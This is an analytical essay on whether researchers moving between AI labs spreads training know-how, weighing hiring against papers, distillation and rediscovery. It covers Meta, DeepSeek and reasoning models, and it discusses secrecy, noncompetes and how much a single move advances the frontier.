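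Andrew Tulloch, whose departure became known in September 2026, was by contrast at Meta for most of the rebuilding and for all four releases of Muse Spark. He presumably knows which changes made training more efficient and which experiments failed. By then Meta was close to the frontier, so its methods were worth much more to a competitor than a year earlier.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Tulloch or anyone else who left Meta has passed on its methods, for the same reason that xAI could not show what OpenAI had learned from former xAI engineers. Meta seems to have kept what it needed, since it released Muse Wonder and Muse Ember in the two months after the news of Tulloch's departure. The models were no doubt well advanced before he left, but the code and training methods stayed with Meta.

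### A follower that caught up

Meta's record is consistent with a lab catching up to the leaders. About 17 months after the disappointment of Llama 4, it briefly ranked second among labs on an easier index, then dropped back when the tests became harder. It never had the most capable model in any of the overall rankings here. It led on individual tests, including one of banking customer service in September, but most of its main rivals also led on individual tests at some point.

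This is partly what the diffusion view predicts. Meta became much better at training models while OpenAI and Google kept improving, so the know-how was copied more than it was moved. Yet the hiring drive did not visibly speed up the next frontier advance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google determined when each new level was first reached, and all three were ahead of Meta before the hiring drive and again at the end of 2026.

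Meta came closest to advancing the state of the art on price. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task on the Intelligence Index, and no model that scored as well was cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score and cost $0.95. In November, Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. But these figures are based on what Meta charges, and its advertising income means it can afford to sell a model for less than it costs to run.

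## Would the know-how spread if nobody moved?

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Meta's best model, although Moonshot had not, as far as outsiders know, hired senior researchers from the leading American labs. A follower has other ways to learn. It can read papers, download open models, study a rival's product, train on that product's answers, talk to people who work at the rival, or solve the problem itself. Hiring speeds up a lab only if it is faster than the quickest of these:

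$$\text{time gained by hiring} = \min(t_{\text{papers}},\ t_{\text{outputs}},\ t_{\text{talk}},\ t_{\text{rediscovery}},\ \dots) - t_{\text{hiring}}$$

Each *t* is how long the lab would take to get one piece of know-how by that route. Suppose a recruit could pass on a method in one month, the lab would need nine months to rediscover it, and the inventors will publish it in four months. Hiring the recruit then gets the lab the method three months sooner than waiting for the paper. If the inventors publish immediately, the recruit adds only the skill that the paper leaves out.

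### Papers and open models

Papers pass on ideas and formulas well, and sometimes an outline is enough for others to build something similar. In late 2020, DeepMind showed the results of AlphaFold 2, the protein system behind Jumper's Nobel Prize, but described its design only broadly. Within seven months, an academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, puts RoseTTAFold's accuracy at 80.3 percent on a standard measure, against 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. Some of that gap comes from details the academics didn't have, and some may be because they used about half as much compute.

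Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Engineers can see the model's exact architecture and adapt it to new uses, but they can't recover the training data or the failed experiments. DeepSeek publishes detailed papers alongside its models, including one on a design that greatly reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts. American labs can copy that design as easily as Chinese ones can. Ho argues that because leaders and followers can copy each other, copying helps followers catch up less than one might expect.

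### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this with its own reasoning model, R1, using about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) to train smaller models. R1 scored 97.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems, and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 percent. On a harder competition test, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 percent, and a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent.

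Ho's rough guess is that distillation can make up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The distilled model may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and its developer still has to run its own reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had also distilled Claude Fable 5. Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation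 in September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). If the accusations are true, Moonshot's success is weaker evidence of rediscovery than it seems.

Distillation copies what a model can do but doesn't reveal how its developer trained it. A lab that relied on distillation alone would have to wait for each new model to copy, and it may also miss whole areas of capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. One possible reason is that the public versions of the American models have safeguards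 against helping with cyberattacks, so a rival could collect few answers on that subject.

### Products, suppliers and conversation

A product reveals some facts about how it was built. For example, Ho infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the full versions. More importantly, a product shows that something is possible. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile and argues that after one lab makes a breakthrough, others know it can be done and put serious effort into repeating it. The Glasgow physicists were convinced that the sapphire results were real only after visiting Moscow, whereas a product launch can convince every lab on the same day.

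Suppliers that work for several labs see part of what each one is doing. A company that prepares training data knows which tasks its customers are paying for and how they want answers graded, though it normally learns nothing about their architectures. After Meta bought a stake in Scale AI in 2025, Google reportedly planned to stop using Scale, presumably to keep Meta from learning what data it was buying.

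People also share know-how without changing jobs. In the 1980s, the economist Eric von Hippel found that engineers at competing American steel mills routinely told each other about their processes. He argued that this made sense when a secret gave its owner little advantage or a competitor could work it out anyway. An AI researcher could describe a compute multiplier to a friend at a rival lab, but would risk a lawsuit and a very well-paid job. Hints about which directions look promising are safer to share and harder to trace. Skill at rescuing a failing training run would take much longer than one conversation to pass on.

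When none of these routes works, a lab has to run the experiments itself. Ho reports that MiniMax and Z.ai (a Chinese lab formerly called Zhipu) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If they could copy everything they needed, they would have little reason to do that.

### How models like GPT-3 spread

In 2022, Ben Cottier, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied how an earlier generation of models spread. OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, in a paper in May 2020. Cottier counted a model as GPT-3-like if it had a similar design and its developer had trained it with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took. He examined nine models in detail. Two of them, Huawei's PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer group EleutherAI, seemed to be failed attempts to match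 GPT-3.

Cottier distinguished copying from multiple discovery, in which two groups reach the same result independently, often because both build on the same earlier work. He concluded that the difficulty of getting enough compute had slowed the spread most, and that publicity about GPT-3 had sped it up.

A lab can publish even some of the experience of running a large training job. Meta did this for OPT-175B, which came out two years after GPT-3, by releasing the engineers' logbook, which recorded hardware failures, jumps in the loss and restarts. Readers could learn what had gone wrong and what the team had tried, but not how to recognize the next problem in time.

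This history is an imperfect guide to 2026 because the leading labs now publish far less about their best models than OpenAI did about GPT-3. OpenAI's paper gave the model's size, architecture and much of its training recipe.

### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and published charts in which accuracy rose with more of this training and with more thinking time. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from copying it. Rivals therefore had an outline of the method, as the RoseTTAFold team did, and also a working product to study.

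| Release | Lab and model | Days after o1 | What outsiders know about the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | Reinforcement learning; no known hire from OpenAI |
| November 28, 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 | Few details; no known hire from OpenAI |
| December 19, 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 | Few details; Shazeer had returned from Character.AI in August |
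| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | 130 | Detailed paper and open weights |
| January 20, 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi k1.5 | 130 | Technical report; no known hire from OpenAI |
| February 19, 2025 | xAI, Grok 3 mini | 160 | Few details; xAI's founders included former OpenAI staff |
| February 24, 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 | Few details; John Schulman had joined from OpenAI in August 2024 |
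| April 8, 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | 573 | Meta had hired OpenAI reasoning researchers in 2025 |

The early previews were weaker than o1, but DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as the version of o1 that OpenAI had released the month before. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. It has denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, though it accepts that the web pages used to train its base model may have included text written by OpenAI's models.

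The two fastest labs had no known recruit from OpenAI, so hiring was not necessary. But Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and leading expert on reinforcement learning, joined Anthropic about five weeks before OpenAI announced o1. Although Anthropic released its model later than DeepSeek, it may have had the method much earlier. Ho has heard a rumor that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If it is true, Schulman may have told his new colleagues what to expect, or Anthropic may already have been working on the same idea, and release dates can't show which.

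Shazeer also returned to Google before OpenAI released o1, but he came from Character.AI, which had not released a reasoning model, so he is unlikely to have brought OpenAI's method with him.

R1 made the basic method public about five months before Meta hired Bansal and others, so the recruits could save Meta time mainly through their experience making such training work at large scale.

### DeepSeek's homegrown staff

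DeepSeek is the strongest case against the idea that followers depend on hiring from American labs. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of people who wrote the company's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, which links authors to the institutions named on their publications. Of 223 authors, 201 had a known affiliation:

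- 111 of them, or 55 percent, had only ever had affiliations in China.
- 49, or 24 percent, had at some point had one in the United States.
- 31 of those 49 had spent just one year there.

The pair repeated the exercise for the Hoover Institution (2026) after two more papers. The pool had grown to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Eighty had some American affiliation, and they were the most cited group.

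Very few of the American ties in the first study were to a rival lab. Most of the American institutions it lists are universities. The list includes Google, with one author, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. An author who learned machine learning at Stanford brought home a good education, which is different from knowing how OpenAI trains its models.

However, the list also includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell maker, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. OpenAlex may have merged some authors with other people of the same name. Zegart and Johnston also place Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, which doesn't match the usual accounts of his career. Liang said in a 2024 interview that nobody on the team behind one of the five papers had come back from overseas. Such mistakes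 would exaggerate the authors' foreign ties, so the true share who never left China could be higher than 55 percent.

Other weaknesses have the opposite effect. A job at a company that published nothing would not appear in the catalog. The author lists include data annotators and business staff, who are less likely than researchers to have worked abroad. Among the 31 people who contributed to all five papers, half of those with known affiliations had spent time outside China. Counting by country also misses what people learned from American companies while in China. Daya Guo, one of R1's core contributors, did part of his doctoral work with Microsoft's research lab in Beijing.

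The study covers movement between countries but not between companies, so its percentages would be the same if DeepSeek had hired all its staff from Chinese competitors. Luo Fuli, another of the 31, worked at Alibaba before DeepSeek and later left for the phone maker Xiaomi. DeepSeek's record shows that a lab can get close to the frontier without recruiting from OpenAI or Google, but not that movement between Chinese labs is unimportant.

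### Chinese labs that recruited from America

Some of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors did hire from American labs. In early 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google after about 17 years to lead basic AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. Both companies evidently thought experience at a frontier lab was worth paying for even after R1. But the two men arrived too late to have contributed to the first Chinese reasoning models.

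ByteDance may have needed such people more than its competitors did, because it had given up another way of learning from rivals. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance can also afford far more compute than most Chinese start-ups, so its results would not isolate the effect of Wu's arrival.

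### How many months separate the labs?

The leading American labs often reach similar capabilities within weeks of each other. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the data for its May 2026 comparison of open and closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9. Both were released on February 5, 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, scored 156.6. These differences are well within the margin of error.

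Followers are further behind, though estimates vary with the method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open model with the first public closed model to reach its score. Epoch AI is more lenient, treating an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing center, evaluated a single DeepSeek model. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give estimates for cyber skills alone.

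| Source | Follower | Time behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Amazon Ergo, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open model | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese model | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
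| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Import AI, 2026 | Two open models, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6–7 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that open models' public scores come partly from preparation for familiar kinds of question. All these estimates also depend on release dates. If a leading lab keeps its best model private for three months, a follower that seems four months behind is really seven months behind.

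The gap doesn't shrink steadily. It was smallest around the release of R1, according to *How far behind are open models?*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leader pulls ahead and rivals then identify, reverse-engineer and replicate its advance.

### Why a short gap has more than one explanation

Suppose a follower matches a leader's new method after four months. Someone may have brought the method to the follower in the second month, leaving two months for training. Or the follower's own researchers may have guessed the method from the announcement and spent the same two months testing it. In either case, the follower's model would come out on the same day with similar scores. Distillation, or training on the leader's model outputs, could also produce this result.

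Comparing groups of labs gives only weak evidence that movement spreads know-how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google constantly hire from one another and are weeks apart, while Chinese labs hire from them less often and are months behind. But the three American labs also have similar computing power and read the same papers, so they could easily make the same discoveries independently at about the same time. The Chinese labs have much less compute, which could also explain why they are behind. By Ho's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

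Amazon has plenty of compute and can recruit from any lab in California, yet its best open model was almost three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's. This is some evidence against the view that access to American researchers matters most. But Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi, or Moonshot may have gained more from distillation.

A better test would need the date each lab first used a method, and a record of who had joined before then and what they had worked on. Labs have this information but don't publish it. Even for reasoning models, the best-documented case, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic needed Schulman to develop them.

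## Do labs invest or share less when staff can leave?

Know-how can spread between labs only after one of them has paid to discover it. A lab has less reason to fund research if it expects rivals to hire away the staff who know the results. It may also stop publishing, or hide results from most of its own staff. If labs react this way, free movement of staff spreads a larger share of what labs discover, but labs discover less.

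### Arrow's problem

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why firms might do too little research. A discovery can be expensive to make but cost almost nothing to pass on, so the firm that makes it pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone who finds out. Arrow doubted that any law could prevent this entirely, since people who use information tend to reveal it, and he mentioned staff moving between firms as one way it spreads. Secrets are also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge their value until they have heard them, and by then they no longer need to pay.

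Suppose a lab can spend $60 million on experiments that will find a better training method. The method is worth $100 million to the lab if nobody else has it. If a researcher takes it to a rival, it is worth $50 million to the original lab and $30 million to the rival. A lab that expects the researcher to leave would lose $10 million on the experiments, so it doesn't run them. Yet the method would have been worth $80 million to the two labs together, $20 million more than the experiments cost.

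### Paying researchers to stay

In *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel* (1983), Ariel Pakes and Shmuel Nitzan asked how a firm should pay a scientist who could later use the project's results at a rival. They argued that a well-designed contract can solve much of Arrow's problem. In the example, the method is worth at most $30 million to the rival, so it will offer the researcher no more than that. Her current lab would lose $50 million if she left, so it can afford to match the offer. It promises her $30 million in shares that she receives only if she stays, and keeps $70 million, which more than covers the experiments.

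A researcher who expects such a payment should also accept lower pay at the start. If she gives up the full $30 million, she has in effect paid for what she learned, and the lab is back to $100 million, so her freedom to leave has cost it nothing.

Sometimes the best contract lets the researcher leave. If the rival works in a different market and could make $70 million from the method, it will outbid the old lab, and the two labs will together make $120 million instead of $100 million. Under contracts like these, researchers leave only when the move raises the labs' combined profits, which isn't always when it would help the field. Two labs with the same method may have to cut their prices. That helps users but lowers the labs' combined profits, so the old lab pays the researcher to stay and the know-how doesn't spread.

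AI labs pay people in ways that reward staying. They hand over shares in stages, and The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was giving many researchers and engineers bonuses spread over two years. These methods can fail, as when Tulloch left Meta within a year of joining, despite his pay package.

Retention pay also becomes very expensive when many people know the same secret. If three researchers know the method in the example, the rival needs to hire only one of them, but the lab has to keep all three. At $30 million each, that leaves $10 million to cover $60 million of experiments. Lower starting salaries could make up the difference in theory, but few AI researchers would accept them when rivals are offering so much. The lab may find it cheaper to share the method with fewer people.

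### What happens when leaving gets harder

If Arrow's problem is serious, firms should invest more once the law makes it harder for staff to leave. Jeffers (2024), in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, tested this using LinkedIn employment histories and changes in how readily states enforce noncompetes. Most of those changes came from state supreme court rulings, according to the paper's 2018 version. Stricter enforcement reduced departures, especially from jobs that depend on specialized knowledge. Established firms that relied on such jobs then invested in physical capital at a higher rate, but fewer new firms started in the same sectors.

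Research by Abhinav Gupta, a finance professor at the University of North Carolina, suggests a similar split. Less movement between firms appears to help established companies and harm start-ups, according to the Kenan Institute's *How Labor Mobility Affects the Economy and Workers*.

Physical capital means buildings and equipment, so Jeffers's result doesn't show that firms did more research. In *A Spanner in the Works*, Kannan, Pinheiro and Turtle (2022) studied states that adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which PepsiCo used to keep its former manager out of Quaker Oats. Local firms raised capital spending by 3.5 percent and capital per worker by 5.5 percent, but did not increase R&D. Kannan and colleagues explain this with a model in which restricting movement makes staff turnover more costly, so firms rely more on equipment. Johnson and colleagues, by contrast, found that R&D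 spending rose when noncompetes became easier to enforce, though patents fell.

Firms may also change what kind of research they do. Suppose a safe project is certain to earn $20 million, while a risky one has a one-in-four chance of earning $100 million and otherwise earns nothing. The risky project is worth $25 million on average, so the firm should choose it. But if rivals will hire away the team after a breakthrough and halve the project's earnings, the average drops to $12.5 million. Rivals won't poach the team on the safe project, so the firm chooses the safe project instead.

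Conti (2014), in *Do non-competition agreements lead firms to pursue risky R&D projects?*, studied American patent applications from 1990 to 2000. In states that enforced non-competes more strictly, companies' inventions were more likely to be either breakthroughs or failures, and more likely to be in new technical areas. This is the best evidence for the theory that free movement discourages ambitious research, but it conflicts with the larger study by Johnson and colleagues, in which breakthrough patents fell more than others when enforcement became stricter.

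The results may be mixed partly because the managers who choose projects have their own careers to protect. *Mobility Restrictions and Risk-Related Agency Conflicts* compares companies run by founders with those run by professional chief executives. After a state adopted inevitable disclosure, the professionals spent less on R&D and advertising than the founders did. An executive who would struggle to find another job has good reason to avoid a project that might fail. If that applies to AI, restrictions on leaving would make Google more cautious than Meta, whose founder still runs it.

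Shi (2018), in *Restrictions on Executive Mobility and Reallocation*, modeled the tradeoff in managers' noncompetes, which encourage firms to invest but keep some managers from moving. In the version published in *Econometrica* in 2023, Shi concluded that the best policy is close to a ban.

*Strategic restraint* (2024) shows with survey data that firms that depend heavily on talent but don't lead their industry are more likely to go without noncompetes, because this helps them attract skilled staff. Any effect of staff mobility on investment should be strongest at a leading lab, which has the most know-how to lose.

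### Are AI labs holding back?

The leading labs appear willing to invest heavily. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's IPO prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Investors also seem to accept the risk of departures. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, although several of its founders had left by then. But both companies have customers and products that a departing researcher can't take.

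Spending on computing power is a poor test of Arrow's problem, because departing researchers can't take a data center with them. A lab worried about departures might spend more on chips and less on ideas, much as the firms that Kannan and colleagues studied bought more equipment. Spending on experiments matters more, since staff can carry the results in their heads. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other research rather than on the final training runs of released models. OpenAI spent this money in California, where only pay and loyalty kept its researchers from leaving.

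Labs have good reasons to pay for discoveries that may soon leak. A compute multiplier of 1.5 gives a lab with a $1 billion training budget the equivalent of $500 million in extra computing power. Using the discovery in just one model before a rival learns it may cover the cost of finding it. Competition is another reason to invest. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In Arrow's account, a firm that skips a research project only gives up a profit, but an AI lab that skips one may fall behind and lose existing customers.

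Free movement may still affect investment. The labs might spend even more on experiments, or choose riskier ones, if they could keep their staff. But any such effect has not stopped them from spending billions of dollars on research.

### Telling fewer people

Labs try to limit how many people know each secret. In 2023, Amodei described to Patel a need-to-know rule for compute multipliers that Anthropic had adopted a few months earlier. He compared it to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. Very few people could leak all of the secrets, though more could leak one.

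This greatly reduces what one person can take to a rival. Ten multipliers of 1.2 compound to about 6.2, so someone who knew all ten could make the rival's computing power go about six times as far. Someone who knew only two could make it go 1.44 times as far (1.2 × 1.2). The lab also has to pay fewer people to stay.

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted similar rules, which staff called "tenting". While OpenAI was developing o1, people could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had been let into the tent. The company also kept some of its technology on computers not connected to the internet and used fingerprint scans to control access to certain rooms.

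Less is public about access rules in 2026, but AI models have made them harder to design. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A lab that divides its secrets among its staff must now also decide which secrets each model may see. A model with access to every project could spot connections that no employee is allowed to see, but anyone who could question it freely might learn far more than the secrets they were given.

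Secrecy within a lab slows its research. A team that cannot learn of another team's dead ends may spend months repeating them. People also combine fewer ideas. Twelve findings can be paired in 66 ways, but if three teams have four findings each and don't share them, they can try only 18 of those pairs. People told the *Financial Times* that tenting at OpenAI made it harder to work across teams at first, because a person had access to either everything or nothing.

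The wartime project to build the atomic bomb faced the same choice. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted scientists to know only what they needed for their own jobs. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, persuaded him to let scientists there discuss their work with one another, and held a regular colloquium for them. But Los Alamos was isolated and guarded, and its scientists couldn't leave for a competitor. An AI lab that let its researchers talk this freely would give each of them more knowledge to take to the next job.

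### Publishing less

Labs have also become slower to share results with outsiders. In early 2023, according to the *Washington Post*, Jeff Dean told Google's researchers that the company would hold back papers on AI until it had turned the work into products. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had brought in stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The company still published hundreds of papers a year, but researchers doubted it would now release anything like the Transformer paper.

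Delaying a paper makes hiring the people who wrote it more valuable to a rival lab. If a recruit could pass on a method in one month and its inventors would publish it after four, hiring would save the rival three months. With a six-month embargo, the paper would come out after ten months, and a rival that could rediscover the method in nine would save eight months by hiring.

Wartime records give some idea of how such secrecy harms a whole field. During the Second World War, the US government ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The economist Daniel Gross found that these orders reduced the number of later inventions that built on the hidden ones. A six-month embargo is much milder, though six months is a long time in AI.

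Freedom to leave can also push a lab to publish more, because many researchers want their work to be known. In a 2004 study of job offers to biologists, the economist Scott Stern found that employers who let scientists do and publish their own research paid them about 25 percent less. A lab that forbids publishing therefore has to pay more or lose people. A former DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is a career killer. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that keeping methods closed gives only a temporary advantage, that his company's real protection is what its team has learned, and that sharing its work helps it attract talent.

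### What companies tell investors

Public companies must disclose the risks to their business, and nearly all of them list losing staff. Meta, for example, has warned for years that the loss of key personnel could harm it. Because these warnings are so common, they are weak evidence that departures change what a company does. Most of the annual reports that Johnson and colleagues examined also mentioned trade secrets.

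Anthropic's list of risks is unusually long. Nolan counts about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300, and one of the five she picks out is Amodei's reputation. Mowshowitz devotes a section, "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", to the company's dependence on its staff. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares pay nothing, but they give staff votes on a few matters, which could help to keep them at the company.

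SpaceX, which now owns xAI, mentions staff changes more directly. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* quotes the company as telling investors that it was still making "changes in personnel", among other things, in its AI business. The article also quotes a letter that raised the question of testing xAI's assets for impairment, an unexpected fall in their value. OpenAI submitted its own filing confidentially in June 2026, so its list of risks was not public.

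### Leavers, spies and competitors

When labs explain their secrecy, they rarely mention staff leaving. Amodei told Patel that a company of 1,000 people in which everyone knows every secret is guaranteed to have leakers and spies. The *Financial Times* linked OpenAI's measures to foreign spying and to the release of DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI suspected of having learned from its models. Former Google DeepMind researchers said the company was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could use.

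A company may have departures in mind without telling its staff, but most of these measures would do little to stop departing researchers from taking know-how with them. Fingerprint scans and offline computers can stop a thief from copying files, but researchers still remember what they learned. An embargo stops rivals from reading a paper, but a rival can still learn what is in it by hiring the author. Of the measures described here, only the rules on who may know a secret also limit what a departing researcher can take.

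Google DeepMind's record suggests that noncompetes would not make labs much more open. The company tightened its rules on publishing even though some of its researchers in Britain already had noncompetes, which gave it more power to keep its staff than any lab in California had.

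## Does movement advance the frontier or only help followers catch up?

Meta's hiring drive brought it close to the leading labs but not past them. A move usually advances the frontier only when the new employer combines what the recruit knows with something the old employer lacks.

### Two labs with equal computing power

No lab has published its compute multipliers, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Labs A and B have equal computing power. Lab A has three improvements, with multipliers of 2, 1.5 and 1.3. Lab B has the first of these, plus one with a multiplier of 1.4 that Lab A has never found. A researcher then leaves Lab A for Lab B, taking the improvement with the 1.5 multiplier.

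| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 2 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 3.9 | 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 |
| After the move | 3.9 | 2 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 4.2 |

Lab B overtakes A, and the frontier rises about 8 percent, from 3.9 to 4.2. If B had started with only the improvement worth 2, the recruit would have raised its total to 3.0. B's proportional gain would have been the same, but the frontier would have stayed at 3.9.

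The multipliers are plausible in size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies frequently find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10.

After the move, both labs have the 2 and the 1.5, so the only difference between them is B's 1.4 against A's 1.3. Dividing 1.4 by 1.3 gives the 8 percent. As long as A was ahead before the move, the size of the secret the researcher carries affects how much ground B makes up, but not how far the frontier moves. The frontier advances if B's own secrets are worth more than the ones the recruit didn't bring.

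A recruit who also knew the method behind the 1.3 gain would have taken B to 5.46. Need-to-know rules at A therefore protect its lead but also hold back the frontier.

A move in the other direction would raise the frontier more. If someone took B's 1.4 to A, the leader, A would reach 5.46 and the frontier would rise by 40 percent, because A already has everything else. Shazeer's return to Google from the much smaller Character.AI in 2024 was a move of this kind, although outsiders don't know whether he brought any method that Google lacked.

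### What 8 percent is worth in time

Labs keep finding improvements, so the frontier would have reached 4.2 before long anyway. If efficiency grows by a factor of *r* each year, the move brings that level forward by:

$$\text{days gained} = 365 \times \frac{\ln(4.2/3.9)}{\ln r}$$

A common estimate of *r*, based on models released between 2012 and 2023, is three, which makes the move worth about 25 days. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, uses this estimate.

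Most newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate of 1.6, which excludes gains from better data and larger models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is at the high end.

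| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What the 8 percent is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 58 days |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 3 times | 25 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 15 days |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (2 to 50) | 12 days (39 to 7) |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 days |

MIRI's figure measures how fast it gets cheaper to match a capability that some model has already reached, so it is more relevant to followers than to the leader.

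These figures still overstate the time gained, because labs are also adding computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. Combined with a tenfold gain in efficiency, that makes 50-fold growth a year, and at that rate the 8 percent equals only a week of progress. The pace may also be rising. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that one group concluded Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. If the whole field's pace doubled, the time gained would halve.

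### When lab A falls behind schedule

Lab A has lost an experienced researcher, so its work may slip. How much this matters to the frontier depends on how much B, the new leader, relies on A's later discoveries, which it might learn from papers, products or further recruits. Suppose that A falls *d* days behind, and that a share *q* of B's progress comes from A. Using Epoch AI's tenfold rate, the net effect is:

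$$\text{net days gained} = 12 - q \times d$$

If all of B's progress depended on A's discoveries (*q* = 1), any delay longer than 12 days would make the net effect negative. A's delay wouldn't hold back the frontier if B made all its own discoveries (*q* = 0). With a two-month delay, the net effect turns negative once B gets more than a fifth of its progress from A.

A recent delay gives some idea of how large *q* might be. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Two or three days out of 42 would make *q* about 5 to 7 percent. Lab A would then have to fall more than five months behind before the loss outweighed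 the gain. But *q* would probably be larger in the example, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and has several close rivals, while A has only one.

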